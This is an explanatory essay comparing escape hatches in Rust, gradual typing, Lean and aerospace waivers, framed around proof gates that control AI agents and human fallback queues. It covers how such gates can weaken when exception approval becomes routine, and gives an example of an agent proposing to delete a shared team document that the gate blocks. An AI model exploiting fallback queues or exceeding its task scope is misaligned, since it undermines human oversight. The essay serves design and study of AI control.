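# Escape hatches in verified systems and what they predict for human-reviewed exceptions to AI proof gates

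## What is an escape hatch, and why do checked systems have them?

An escape hatch is a marked, permitted way to get something past a mechanical check without the check showing that it is correct. Programming languages, proof assistants (software for writing proofs and checking them mechanically), and aircraft certification all have them. They matter for AI control because several proposals from 2026 would let an AI system act only with a machine-checked proof, so someone has to decide what happens when no proof is available.

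For example, the compiler for the programming language Rust guarantees memory safety, which means roughly that a program never reads or writes memory it has no right to touch. One rule behind this guarantee is that a program can't hold two references to the same data at once if either can be used to change it. The standard library function `split_at_mut` takes a run of values and an index, and returns two changeable pieces, one on each side of the index. The Rust Book's *Unsafe Rust* first tries to write this function in ordinary Rust, but the compiler rejects the code with an error that it borrows the same values twice. The operation is harmless because the two pieces never overlap, but the compiler's analysis tracks the run of values as a whole and cannot determine that the pieces are separate.

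The programmer can get around this by building the two pieces from raw memory addresses inside an `unsafe` block, after a run-time check that the index does not exceed the length. Anyone who reads those few lines can confirm that both addresses are valid. The compiler now accepts the function, and other code can call it without an `unsafe` block of its own. The same chapter gives a counterexample, an `unsafe` block that makes a run of 10,000 values out of an arbitrary address. The compiler would accept this block too, though the program would probably crash. The compiler does not check that the addresses used in an `unsafe` block are valid, and only the programmer in the first example got them right.

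A cleverer compiler would solve only part of the problem. According to another page of Rust's documentation, the analysis could plausibly cover this simple case, but the general case, with trees and other containers in which two keys may lead to the same value, is "pretty clearly hopeless".

### The basic terms

A *checker* is a program or fixed procedure that accepts or rejects code, a proof or an action by stated rules. In the example, it is the borrow checker, the part of Rust's compiler that checks references. A checker is *sound* if everything it accepts without an escape hatch has the promised property. For instance, a sound memory-safety checker never accepts a program that writes to memory it has already freed. Møller and Schwartzbach (2025) note in *Static Program Analysis* that people call a testing tool sound if every error it reports is genuine, even if it misses others, whereas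 a sound verification tool misses no error of the kind it targets but may raise false alarms.

A *false rejection* is a false alarm of this kind that blocks a harmless program or action because the checker cannot establish that it is harmless. The first version of `split_at_mut` is an example.

An *obligation* is a condition that the person using a hatch must ensure is true. For `split_at_mut`, both addresses must point to valid data, and the check on the index ensures that they do. Rust's *The unsafe keyword* uses the term "proof obligation" for what an unsafe function defines. By writing an unsafe block, the programmer states that they have met it. Programmers can explain how they met it in a comment headed SAFETY. In an example from Rust's *Keyword unsafe*, the comment points to a bounds check one line earlier. The compiler does not check the comment, so its value depends entirely on whoever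 reviews the code.

The *trusted base* is everything that the checker does not check but that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. Designers try to keep it small. CertiBlock, the tool described in *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026), rewrites programs in the teaching language Scratch to make them more efficient. It has 5,352 lines of code outside the trusted base. A bug in those lines cannot make CertiBlock accept a wrong rewrite, because a separate checker recomputes every fact it relies on before accepting one. The stated rule always remains in the trusted base. As the manual of the proof assistant Lean warns, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one its author had in mind.

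A program or proof has *transitive exposure* when it contains no unchecked code or axioms itself but relies on them through its dependencies. For example, Lean's editor shows a blue double tick beside a theorem once Lean has accepted its proof, even if that proof uses an earlier, unfinished result.

### Why a sound checker refuses harmless cases

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is the general reason checked systems have escape hatches. Informally, it states that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, if some programs have the property and others lack it.

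Møller and Schwartzbach show why with a short construction. Suppose an analyser could always determine whether a variable keeps the same value throughout a run. Take any computation and write a program that sets `x` to 17, carries out the computation, and changes `x` to 18 if the computation finishes. Then `x` stays at 17 exactly when the computation runs for ever, so the analyser could determine, for any computation, whether it finishes. That is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no program can solve it. A related argument shows that no analysis can decide whether a program may fail, even among programs that are certain to finish.

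The difficulty arises even in very small programs. One of Møller and Schwartzbach's examples reads three whole numbers and outputs whether their cubes add up to 42. It was an open question from 1954 until 2019 whether the program could ever output "true", when a search that took over a million hours of computing found the answer.

A designer can build a checker that sometimes answers "maybe" but is right whenever it gives a definite answer. To stay sound, a checker used as a gate must treat "maybe" as a refusal. The Rust Book gives this as the first reason why `unsafe` exists, since it is better for the compiler to reject some valid programs than to accept some invalid ones. CertiBlock follows the same policy and therefore rejects some good rewrites. However, Møller and Schwartzbach note that analysers for widely used languages often give up some soundness in exchange for precision or speed.

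The theorem guarantees some false rejections but doesn't determine how many. Checkers can often give useful answers for most realistic programs, and a more precise analysis is always possible. How often people need a hatch therefore depends on the particular checker and the work they do with it, and can only be found by counting.

Other hatches exist because some programs depend on facts outside the checker's rules. A Rust program may call a function written in C, such as the C library's `abs`, which returns the absolute value of a number. The compiler has only a declaration of the function's name and types, and C does not enforce Rust's rules, so a person has to vouch for the call. Similarly, an operating system may have to write to a particular address because a device is attached there. The evidence for that is in the device's documentation, not in the program, so better analysis of the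 program would not supply it.

People also use escape hatches for speed or convenience. In safe Rust, a doubly linked list (a chain in which each item points both forwards and backwards) needs a running count of the references to each item, and raw pointers in an unsafe block avoid that overhead. TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, has a type called `any` that switches off checking for a value. According to O'Reilly's *Unsoundness and the any Type*, `any` is key to moving existing JavaScript programs to TypeScript bit by bit. In Lean, a mathematician can declare an axiom to explore what would follow from an idea before taking the time to prove it. Someone writing an operating system has to use escape hatches, but these uses are optional, so their number depends on habit and on how much trouble the checked alternative would be.

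### Five features for comparing hatches

Escape hatches that look as different as a keyword in a program and a signed waiver in an aerospace project can be compared on five features: who may use the hatch, whether its use leaves a searchable mark, how far a mistake can spread, who reviews it, and whether it expires.

In most programming languages, anyone who can write the code can use the escape hatch, but a project can restrict this. Rustmax's *How Safe and Unsafe Interact* explains that the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of a Rust program bans unsafe code from it, and *Vx* (2026) describes a new language with a compiler flag that has a similar purpose. Aerospace organisations let only named people approve exceptions. At NASA, a project that wants a waiver (a recorded decision by an authority to accept a product that fails a stated requirement) must apply to a designated Technical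 Authority.

A searchable mark shows reviewers where to look only if it appears in the right place. Vx has another flag that lists all the trusted code in a program, including trusted code in the standard libraries. But a programmer can declare the C function `system`, which runs shell commands, to be safe. The list then includes the declaration, while every later call looks like a call to ordinary checked code. TypeScript has had a wider gap. As TypeScript's *Everyday Types* describes, the compiler typically falls back on `any` when it cannot work out a type, which leaves nothing in the source code to search for. A setting called `noImplicitAny` turns these cases into errors. According to Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 6.0* (2026), that version turns the setting on by default as part of a stricter mode. The TypeScript team had argued that leaving this mode off was usually an accident.

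How far a mistake spreads depends on what relies on the hatch, and Lean is the extreme case. Lean's *Axioms* uses a single false axiom to prove in one line that 2 equals 5, and the same axiom could prove any other statement as easily. The spread also depends on what the hatch itself relies on. In Rust's *Stabilize Unsafe Fields*, a line of safe code adds 2 to the recorded length of a list, which breaks a condition that unsafe code elsewhere depends on. A reviewer who reads only the blocks marked unsafe would miss the error. Programmers can limit how much code they have to inspect by keeping such data private to one module, as Rust's *Working with Unsafe* recommends.

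Aviation differs most from programming in how it handles the review and expiry of exceptions. An *open problem report* records a problem that is still open when the product is approved. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), the company seeking approval should classify and assess every such report and summarise them for the other companies affected. Before approval, it should resolve any problem that could contribute to a major or worse failure, unless it can show by mitigation or justification that the safety effect is acceptable. The guidance sets no date for closing the rest. NASA's software handbook comes closer to setting an expiry date, since a waiver request must state its duration, along with a justification and an account of the risk. A newer edition requires the responsible manager to accept the risk formally.

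| Precedent | Who may open it | Searchable mark | How far a mistake can spread | Who reviews it | Does it expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust: `unsafe` | Any programmer, unless the project forbids it | Yes, the keyword | Into any code that calls it; privacy can confine the code to inspect to one module | Nobody, by the language's own rules; the author vouches for it | No |
| Gradual typing: TypeScript's `any` | Any programmer, and the compiler when it cannot infer a type | Only if written out | Wherever the unchecked value travels | Nobody, by the language's own rules | No |
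| Proof assistants: Lean's axioms and unfinished proofs | Anyone writing a proof | Yes; a command lists every axiom a result rests on, inherited ones included | To every result that depends on it | Nobody, by the system's own rules; any reader can audit the list | No, though finished work should contain no unfinished proofs |
| Aerospace: open problem reports and waivers | The applicant reports, an authority approves the product or waiver | Yes, an entry in a report or a managed archive | To the functions of the aircraft or spacecraft concerned | The applicant and the authority | Open reports: no set date. NASA waivers: the request states a duration |

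A Rust programmer who writes `unsafe` normally believes that the code is correct, even though the compiler hasn't confirmed it. With an open problem report or a waiver in aerospace, everyone involved already knows that the product fails to meet some requirement, and they have to judge whether the shortfall is tolerable.

### Proof gates with a human fallback

A *proof gate* lets an AI system act only if a machine-checked proof shows that the action obeys stated rules. In an example from *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), an AI agent is told to delete a user's draft notes once they are more than 30 days old. The gate allows it to delete a 52-day-old file that the user owns. When the agent proposes to delete a design document from a folder shared with the user's team, the proof fails, the gate blocks the deletion, and the agent has to plan again. A *human fallback* is a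 rule that sends actions without a proof to a person, who may approve them. The actions waiting for that person form the *fallback queue*. Designs differ on whether to include a human fallback. Under *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a task may simply fail if it lacks a proof, while *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) provides for records of human approval and a limited budget for review.

Proofs are routine to check but can be very hard to find. A fallback queue would therefore mix harmless actions whose proofs nobody managed to find with harmful ones for which no proof exists, and a person would have to tell them apart. If the queue is short and the person looks carefully, the fallback weakens the gate only a little. If the queue is long, or if approval becomes a habit, much of what the AI system does will depend on human judgement instead of proof. The precedents offer evidence on whether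 exceptions stay few and whether people examine them well.

The comparison is limited because a gate has to allow or block actions as they arise, while the agent waits in the middle of a task. With Rust, gradual typing and proof assistants, people can review the code or proofs before anyone uses them, and aviation authorities decide about open problems before they approve a product.

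## What does Rust's unsafe keyword allow, and what contains a mistake?

Rust's compiler rules out most memory errors by controlling access to data while part of the program is changing it. Each value has one owner, usually a variable, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, but a reference that can change the value must be the only reference to that value in use. This is the rule that caused the problem with `split_at_mut`.

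*Safe Systems Programming in Rust*, an introductory article, explains the reason with a list of two numbers. A C++ program can keep a pointer to the second number and then add a third number to the list. If the list no longer fits in its block of memory, the program copies it to a larger block and frees the old one. The pointer still refers to the freed memory, which may now hold anything. Rust's compiler rejects the equivalent program because it would change the list while a reference into it is still in use.

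Mistakes in unsafe code can cause *undefined behaviour*. The compiler optimises every program on the assumption that certain things never happen, and if one does happen, the program may do anything. *Miri* (Jung, Kimock and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the testing tool of that name, gives a three-line example. The program makes a small integer out of memory that it never filled in, then asserts that the integer is less than zero, equal to zero or greater than zero. With optimisations on, the assertion fails. If the programmer moves the line that prints the integer to just before the assertion, the error disappears.

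### What unsafe permits

Cook, Delmas and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, list five operations that unsafe code can use and that the compiler does not check for memory safety:

- following a raw pointer, which is a bare memory address without the borrowing rules
- calling an unsafe function
- using a global variable that the program can change
- implementing an unsafe trait (a trait is a set of abilities that a type promises to have)
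- accessing a field of a union, a value whose bytes the program can interpret as more than one type

Putting ordinary code inside an unsafe block doesn't turn off any checks. The compiler still rejects conflicting references and mismatched types. If a programmer writes `list[12]`, the program still checks at run time that the list has a thirteenth item, as O'Reilly's *Unsafe Code* notes, and stops if it doesn't. To skip that check, the programmer has to call `get_unchecked` instead.

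Marking a function `unsafe` places an obligation on its callers, while marking a block `unsafe` records the author's claim to have met the obligations of every operation inside. The obligation for `get_unchecked`, which its documentation should state, is that the index lies within the list. If a function checks the index before calling `get_unchecked` in an unsafe block, anyone can safely call that function with any index. If the author leaves out the check, they should mark the whole function unsafe, which passes the obligation to its callers.

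Traits work the same way. Rust's `Send` trait identifies types that a program can safely hand from one thread to another. A programmer who writes `unsafe impl Send` for a type personally vouches that it is safe to send. Microsoft's *Safety Guidelines* give an example of abuse, a wrapper called `AlwaysSend` that declares anything placed inside it safe to send.

By default, the body of an unsafe function also counts as an unsafe block, so a single keyword both imposes an obligation on callers and permits every unchecked operation inside. This blurs the distinction between imposing an obligation and claiming to have met one. According to Rust's reference, programmers can change this default with a lint (an automatic check for questionable code) called `unsafe_op_in_unsafe_fn`. They then have to write separate unsafe blocks within the function, so a reviewer can see which lines need justification.

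### Why the module is the unit to audit

The module below stores up to eight sensor readings. The field `len` records how many slots are in use, and it is private because it lacks the word `pub`.

```rust
pub mod sensor {
    pub struct Readings {
        slots: [u8; 8],
        len: usize,
    }

    impl Readings {
        pub fn new() -> Self {
            Readings { slots: [0; 8], len: 0 }
        }

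        pub fn push(&mut self, value: u8) {
            self.slots[self.len] = value; // bounds check applies
            self.len += 1;
        }

        pub fn last(&self) -> Option<u8> {
            if self.len == 0 {
                return None;
            }
            // SAFETY: len is never more than 8, so len - 1 is in bounds.
            Some(unsafe { *self.slots.get_unchecked(self.len - 1) })
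        }

        pub fn skip(&mut self) {
            self.len += 1; // the bug
        }
    }
}
```

Without `skip`, this module is sound. `push` uses ordinary indexing, so trying to store a ninth reading stops the program before `len` exceeds 8. The unchecked read in `last` relies on that limit, and its comment is true.

The function `skip` makes the comment false. It contains one line of ordinary arithmetic and no unsafe code, and the compiler accepts it. But if a program calls `skip` nine times on a new set of readings and then `last`, the program reads the byte after the end of the array.

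Ralf Jung's *The Scope of Unsafe* (2016) discusses a similar bug in `Vec`, Rust's standard growable list, where a safe function sets a wrong length. The wrong length would do no harm without the unsafe code, but Jung blames the safe function because anyone repairing `Vec` would delete it, not rewrite the unsafe code to tolerate a wrong length. He also describes a second type with the same fields and the same function, which is harmless there because no unsafe code relies on the length. The two type definitions differ only in what the fields are intended to mean, which the compiler does not record.

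In an example from Rust's *Working with Unsafe*, changing `<` to `<=` in the check before an unchecked read lets the read go out of bounds, even though the check is outside the unsafe block. The Rust Book says that any memory-safety error must be within an unsafe block. That is good advice on where to start looking, but a reviewer also needs to inspect the safe code that the block relies on.

Because `len` is private, any function that breaks the limit must be in the `sensor` module. If `len` were public, a reviewer would have to read every program that used the module. Microsoft's guidelines therefore treat the module as the boundary. A safe function may rely on what other functions in its module guarantee, but the module must not expose a safe function that can cause undefined behaviour. Programmers may break most of the guidelines for a good reason, but not this one.

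The boundary limits where the mistake can be but not the damage, because unsafe code that writes to the wrong address can corrupt data belonging to any part of the program.

### What RustBelt proved

Rust programmers usually wrap unsafe code in a safe interface. A library may use unsafe operations internally, but safe code that calls it should never be able to cause undefined behaviour through it. *Safe Systems Programming in Rust* considers two alternatives. The language's designers could build in types such as `Vec`, but they would have to write them in some unchecked language, which would be no safer, and programmers could no longer write their own variants. Or the designers could make the type system powerful enough to verify such code, but then programmers would need to know how to use a theorem prover.

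Safe interfaces leave open whether a whole program is safe when it combines checked code with many wrapped pieces of unchecked code. Jung, Jourdan and colleagues (2018), in *RustBelt*, gave the first machine-checked proof of this for a realistic subset of the language. The standard way to prove a language safe is to show that its typing rules never admit a bad program. That method can't cover unsafe code, which breaks the rules on purpose. RustBelt instead defines what each type promises about a program's behaviour, however the programmer wrote the code. The proof has three parts:

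1. Any code that follows the typing rules keeps the promises of its types.
2. Any program that keeps those promises never makes an invalid memory access and has no data race, which is a clash between threads using the same memory without coordination.
3. A particular library keeps the promises of its interface, even though it contains unsafe code.

Jung and colleagues proved parts 1 and 2 once, for all programs in their model. Someone has to prove part 3 by hand for each library. If every library containing a program's unsafe code has such a proof, the whole program is safe. This matters because libraries can interact. An earlier Rust bug arose only when a program combined several libraries that each seemed safe on their own.

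RustBelt's proof for `Mutex`, a lock that lets threads take turns with shared data, must show, for example, that one of two conditions holds at every moment. Either the lock's flag is true and the thread that took the lock has access to the data, or the flag is false and the lock holds that access. The proof lends the data to the thread only for a limited period. Giving the thread the data outright would not work, because a program can lose track of a lock and never release it. The thread would then keep its access for good, while the proof later treated the lock's owner as the only one with access.

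The researchers completed such proofs for several important libraries, including those for reference counting, locks and starting threads. During the project, they found a previously unknown bug in Rust's standard library.

However, the proofs concern a small model language called λRust, and the libraries are versions rewritten for it. The verified `Mutex`, for example, uses a simple lock written by the researchers, while the real one relied on the operating system's. The model also leaves out traits, automatic clean-up of values, unwinding after a fatal error, and the faster, less orderly forms of communication between threads, which later work added. The omissions matter because traits and automatic clean-up had both caused soundness bugs in Rust itself. Proving a library correct in this way also takes a deep background in formal semantics, so most programmers have to rely on less demanding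 controls.

### Comments, lints and bans

The control that takes the least effort is the SAFETY comment, which explains why an unsafe block is correct. *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort* (Le Blanc and Lam, 2025) quotes one from the standard library's code for heaps, a data structure that keeps its largest item at the top. The comment justifies an unsafe call on the ground that the program creates the object involved only for heaps that are not empty. Clippy, Rust's linter, can flag unsafe blocks that have no SAFETY comment.

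A linter can detect a missing comment, but not a wrong one. Miri once found that Rust's most widely used random-number library was reading data from misaligned addresses. The programmers knew about the issue and had written separate code for different processors, with a comment in the x86 version that x86 processors allow such reads. They do, but Rust forbids them on every processor, and the compiler may optimise on the assumption that they never happen.

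Many unsafe blocks need little argument to show that they are safe. Le Blanc and Lam studied functions that call `transmute`, which reinterprets a value's bytes as a different type. In the part of the standard library they were verifying, 67% of the functions that called it directly were trivially safe. For instance, `as_bytes` treats text as a series of bytes, which is always safe because any byte is valid in such a series. The compiler still requires the `unsafe` keyword because the rule covers every call to `transmute`.

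A project can also ban unsafe code with `forbid(unsafe_code)`, described in the previous section. The ban covers the project's own code but not the libraries it depends on, which leaves a large gap. *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* (Evans, Campbell and Soffa, 2020) found unsafe code somewhere in the call chains of more than half of Rust libraries.

### Miri and what it can miss

Miri runs a program and reports an error when it encounters undefined behaviour. It interprets an intermediate form of the program step by step instead of compiling it to machine code. This lets it track information that an ordinary run does not, such as which bytes the program has initialised and which block of memory each pointer came from.

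Suppose a program has two variables, x and y, and calculates the address of x by doing arithmetic on a pointer to y. The address is correct, but the program isn't allowed to use the resulting pointer to write to x, because the compiler assumes that a pointer derived from y never reaches x. In the compiled program, this pointer is the same number as an ordinary pointer to x. Miri can report the error because it records that the pointer came from y.

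Jung and colleagues ran Miri on the test suites of the 100,778 most downloaded Rust packages. They set aside packages that did not build or had no tests, which left 59,136. Miri ran the tests of 51.8% of these successfully, and found undefined behaviour in 7.8%. Another 21.7% used an operation that Miri does not support, and most of the rest ran out of time or failed for other reasons. On a small benchmark, Miri took about 3,000 to 7,000 times as long as the compiled program. That is tolerable for most tests but too slow for typical fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs.

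The researchers describe Miri as the first tool to find all "de-facto" undefined behaviour in deterministic Rust programs. They say "de-facto" because Rust has no settled definition of undefined behaviour. Miri instead follows what the current compiler assumes, so a program that passes today could fail under a later version. If a program is not deterministic because its threads can run in different orders, Miri tries only one order per run and can miss bugs. In one example it found a data race in about 90% of runs, and in another a subtler ordering bug in about 25%.

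Miri also checks only the code that a test runs. *Yuga* (2023), a study of a different bug-finding tool, tested Miri on 27 programs with planted bugs. Miri caught all 27 when the programs included code that triggered the bugs, and none without that code.

Miri can also miss violations of Rust's rules in programs that include code in other languages. *Securing Mixed Rust with Hardware Capabilities* (2025) reports that a tool called CapsLock found eight previously unknown violations in tests that Miri could not handle. Miri did detect the violations when the researchers rewrote simplified versions of the faulty code entirely in Rust, so it had missed them because it could not handle the original code, not because its rules failed to cover them.

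Miri's developers are working on both limits. According to *What's "new" in Miri (and also, there's a Miri paper!)* (2025), Miri has experimental support for running compiled code from other languages, but does not check that code for undefined behaviour. The developers have also begun to connect Miri to GenMC, a tool that can explore every possible behaviour of a multithreaded program with no unbounded loops. The combination is still slow and requires a custom build.

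### Verifying the standard library

Nearly every Rust program depends on the standard library, which relies heavily on unsafe code. In November 2024, Amazon and the Rust Foundation began a public effort to verify the library. They divide the work into challenges, most with a cash reward, and a committee judges whether each solution proves the right property.

Le Blanc and Lam report that participants had completed 9 of 27 challenges by October 2025. In the library's core component, 361 (3.98%) of the 9,078 functions that are unsafe or use unsafe code had formal contracts. A contract specifies precisely what a function requires of its callers and what it guarantees in return, so it serves the same purpose as a SAFETY comment but can be checked by a tool.

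Writing proofs by hand was too slow for a library of almost 34,000 functions, so the team automated part of the work, mainly with a model checker called Kani. Kani checks a function using symbols that stand for all possible inputs, rather than the particular inputs a test would use, and explores every path the function could take. It repeats loops only up to a set limit, but reports a failure if that limit is too low. *Kani* (2026) lists several other projects that run it routinely, including Firecracker, which runs virtual machines for Amazon's cloud services, and a timekeeping library used on the Blue Ghost Mission 1 Moon landing.

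Autoharness, a new component of Kani, generates the set-up code for these checks. By March 2026, according to Cook and colleagues, it had produced checks for 16,748 functions, of which 11,970 passed. The other 4,778 failed because of time limits, unsupported features or missing descriptions of outside code. Autoharness skipped about 17,200 more, over half of them because they are generic. Generic functions work with many types, and Kani needs a specific one.

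The total of 11,970 is about 35% of the library, but most of these functions are not the ones that contain unsafe code.

| Kind of function | Number in the library | Passed the automatic check | Passed with a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | About 7,500 | 806 | 184 |
| Safe, with unsafe code inside | About 3,000 | 970 | 44 |
| Other safe functions | About 23,500 | 10,194 | 67 |

Of the 806 unsafe functions, 622 passed without a contract, which means that Kani found no problem whatever inputs they received. That is odd, because programmers mark a function unsafe when they think callers have to be careful. Some of these functions may be unsafe for a reason Kani doesn't check, and in others Kani may be missing a real problem. Cook and colleagues say that telling these cases apart requires human review or other tools. The strongest results are for the 989 functions that passed with a contract,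 including 694 from proofs written by hand.

Kani does not check for data races or conflicting references. It also does not check whether functions preserve conditions such as a `Vec`'s length never exceeding its capacity, the kind of condition `skip` broke in the example above. Other tools in the project check some of these properties. A contributor used one of them, VeriFast, to verify 19 functions of the standard linked list for lists of any length, although VeriFast does not fully check the reference rules either. Nobody has completed either of the two challenges on code shared between threads.

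The effort has found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability. Cook and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier testing, including with Miri, had worked well. Le Blanc and Lam think it could be further evidence that the library is safe, or could reflect confirmation bias, because participants set out to prove functions correct and not to find bugs. Only about a tenth of the unsafe functions have gone through the automatic check, so the result is weak evidence about the rest.

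The participants corrected inaccurate SAFETY comments and added `unsafe` annotations that were missing from the core component. Missing annotations are a particular problem for reviewers because a search for the keyword will not find them.

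## What does gradual typing leave unchecked?

Usually nothing checks the operations in a Rust unsafe block, even at run time. Gradual typing, which mixes checked and unchecked code in one program, allows a safer escape hatch. A language can let code past the compiler and still check each value that code produces when it arrives, for example by testing whether it is a number, but the most widely used gradually typed languages omit this test.

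A *type* is a kind of value, such as a number, a piece of text, or a function from numbers to numbers. In a statically typed language, the compiler checks types before the program runs and rejects a program that, for example, adds 1 to `true`. In a dynamically typed language such as Python or JavaScript, each value has a label for its type, which the program uses when it performs an operation. Python stops with an error at `"23" + 1`, while JavaScript turns the number into text and produces `"231"`. Static checking finds mistakes earlier but also rejects some programs that would have run correctly. Dynamic checking lets every program start, so some mistakes appear only when somebody is using it.

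### The unknown type and consistency

In *Gradual Typing for Functional Languages*, Siek and Taha (2006) combined static and dynamic typing in one language. If a programmer leaves a parameter without a type, the compiler gives it the unknown type, written `?`. The unknown type can also be part of a larger type, so `? → number` is the type of a function that accepts anything and returns a number. TypeScript's `any` plays much the same role.

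A simple static checker accepts a function call only if the argument's type equals the parameter's type. Siek and Taha replaced equality with a looser relation called *consistency*, written `~`, which requires only that the known parts of two types agree. It has four rules, in which the Greek letters stand for any types:

1. `τ ~ τ`
2. `τ ~ ?`
3. `? ~ τ`
4. If `σ₁ ~ τ₁` and `σ₂ ~ τ₂`, then `σ₁ → σ₂ ~ τ₁ → τ₂`

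Suppose a function called `map` applies another function to every item in a list of numbers, and expects that function to have the type `number → number`. A programmer gives it a function that adds 1 but leaves out the parameter's type, so the function has the type `? → number`. The checker can accept the call by this derivation:

- `? ~ number`, by rule 3
- `number ~ number`, by rule 1
- therefore `? → number ~ number → number`, by rule 4

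No rule connects `boolean` with `number`, so the checker still rejects a call that passes `true` to a parameter marked as a number.

If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. Consistency must not be transitive in this way. Rule 2 gives `number ~ ?` and rule 3 gives `? ~ boolean`, so if consistency were transitive, `number ~ boolean` would also hold. The same two steps would connect any two types, and the checker would never find a mismatch, even in a program with every type written out.

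Siek and Taha ran into a version of this problem in their first attempt, which built on an earlier system by Thatte. That system lets the compiler silently convert any value to the unknown type and then to a specific one, so a program can pass `true` to a function on numbers. Thatte added a second pass to catch conversions that are bound to fail, but it misses this call because the compiler can also convert the function to the unknown type and then to a function that accepts anything. Siek and Taha used consistency instead, and proved that a fully typed program gets the same verdict as it would from an ordinary static checker. They checked the proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle.

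### One mistake with and without a guard

In the TypeScript program below, `nextAge` expects a number, but it receives text through a caller that uses `any`.

```typescript
function nextAge(age: number): number {
  return age + 1;
}

function fromForm(form: any) {
  return nextAge(form.age);
}

const next = fromForm({ age: "23" });
```

The compiler accepts this program because `form` has the type `any`, and so does everything read from it.

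In Siek and Taha's design, the compiler inserts a run-time check, called a *cast*, wherever it accepted types that were consistent but not equal. Here it would insert one around `form.age`, from `?` to `number`. The cast would fail when the text arrived, and the program would stop before `nextAge` began. Siek and Taha proved that if a program in their language finishes, it either returns a value of the expected type or stops with a cast error. A value of the wrong type therefore can't get into the checked part, even if the programmer skips the compiler's check.

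TypeScript instead erases the types and produces plain JavaScript, which doesn't check the text. `nextAge` returns `"231"`, and `next` holds that text although the compiler has recorded it as a number. If a later line evaluates `next > 100`, JavaScript converts the text to a number and the result is true. If a later line calls `next.toFixed(0)`, which works only on numbers, the program crashes there. That line could be in a file with no `any`, which would then have transitive exposure to the `any` in `fromForm`. TypeScript's *Soundness* page gives a shorter example, which converts `"23"` to `any` and then to `number`. It explains that a sound language would sometimes check such data at run time, whereas TypeScript's types are meant to have no effect on the running program.

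Python's usual tools take the same approach. *Is Sound Gradual Typing Dead?* (Takikawa, Feltey and colleagues, 2016) lists the Python checker mypy among the systems that add no run-time checks. Python's own dynamic checks would stop the addition in `nextAge`, but only after the text had entered the typed function. If the function doubled the age instead, Python would repeat the text and return `"2323"`.

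A guard can check a number once, as it crosses from untyped to typed code. It can't do that for a function, because Rice's theorem rules out a general test of what a function will return. The language has to wrap the function and check its arguments and result on every call. Lists that a program can change need wrappers too. *Sound Gradual Typing* (Bauman, Bolz-Tereick and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a typed module shares a list of integers with an untyped module, which tries to write text into it. Typed Racket, a gradually typed version of Racket, puts a wrapper around the list that stops the write. The untyped module's other reads and writes also have to go through the wrapper.

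### What the blame theorem says

In *Well-typed programs can't be blamed*, Wadler and Findler (2009) label each cast so that an error message can identify the one that failed. They also distinguish which side made the mistake. Blame is *positive* when the code inside the cast supplied a bad value, as when a cast function returns a bad result. It is *negative* when the code around the cast misused a good value, for instance by passing that function a bad argument.

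The theorem compares how precise the two types in a cast are. Every type is at least as precise as the unknown type and as itself. A function type is at least as precise as another if its parameter type and its result type both are. Suppose a well-typed program contains a cast from type `S` to type `T`, and its label appears nowhere else in the program. Then:

- If `S` is at least as precise as `T`, the cast never produces positive blame.
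- If `T` is at least as precise as `S`, the cast never produces negative blame.

When typed code hands a function to untyped code, the cast goes from a more precise type to a less precise one, and only the untyped code around the cast can be at fault. When an untyped value enters typed code, the cast goes the other way, and only the code that supplied the value can be at fault. A guarded version of the age program would therefore blame the untyped code for the text.

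To prove this, Wadler and Findler define one relation between types that rules out positive blame and another that rules out negative blame. They show that if a program's casts satisfy the relevant relation at the start, they still satisfy it after each step of execution, and that no step from such a state can assign that kind of blame.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It determines what is to blame for a failure but doesn't prevent the failure. Wadler and Findler acknowledge that their type-safety result does "not guarantee a great deal" by itself, since a program can still end in blame.

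Well-typed code can even be blamed when the other side has stricter types. One of Wadler and Findler's programs takes a function that subtracts 2, correctly typed as integer to integer, and casts it to a type that accepts and returns only non-negative integers. The program applies the function to 3, which gives 1, and then to 1, which gives −1. The cast fails and blames the subtraction function, because its original type allows negative results and the new type does not.

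The theorem also does not establish that the types are correct. Suppose a function has always handled both numbers and text, and a programmer adding types mistakenly marks its parameter as a number. A guard would blame every untyped caller that passes text, even though the error is in the new type.

Without casts, the program cannot assign blame. The TypeScript version of the age program crashes at `next.toFixed(0)`, a correct line of typed code, and the programmer has to trace the value back to the form.

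### What the guard costs

Takikawa and colleagues measured how much these checks slow programs in Typed Racket, where programmers add types one module at a time. They took 12 programs with between 2 and 16 modules and wrote a typed and an untyped version of each module. They timed every combination of these versions, because a team might stop adding types at any of them, and repeated each timing 30 times. The largest program had 65,536 combinations.

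One program, `suffixtree`, finds the longest piece of text that two inputs share. With all six modules typed, it ran about 30% faster than with none, because the compiler could use the types to optimise it. But a programmer who typed the `label` module first would have made the program 88 times slower. Typing a second module would have raised the slowdown to 104 times, and typing the next three would have barely reduced it, so the program would have been fast again only after the sixth was typed.

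The results varied widely between programs, as these five show. The times are multiples of the untyped program's running time.

| Program | Modules | Fully typed | Slowest combination | Combinations at most 3 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lnm` | 6 | 0.28 | 1.14 | 100% |
| `gregor` | 13 | 1.22 | 4.72 | 69% |
| `suffixtree` | 6 | 0.72 | 105.27 | 9% |
| `snake` | 8 | 0.92 | 121.51 | 2% |
| `synth` | 10 | 1.03 | 85.90 | 1% |

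In the slowest version of `snake`, a simple game, the checks took 98% of the running time. The programs with the worst results had boundaries between modules that constantly exchange data. Takikawa and colleagues concluded that sound gradual typing was "dead" with the technology of the time, but cautioned that their programs were small and that Racket's compiler did not optimise the checks.

Bauman and colleagues replied a year later with results from Pycket, an experimental compiler that optimises a program while it runs. Pycket records the path the program takes through a loop and compiles that path as a unit, so once a check shows that a value is an integer, the compiler can drop later checks of the same fact. On the same programs, Pycket removed over 90% of the overhead in typical cases. Its worst slowdown was just over 10 times, compared with nearly 70 times for a version of Racket that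 its developers had improved since the first study.

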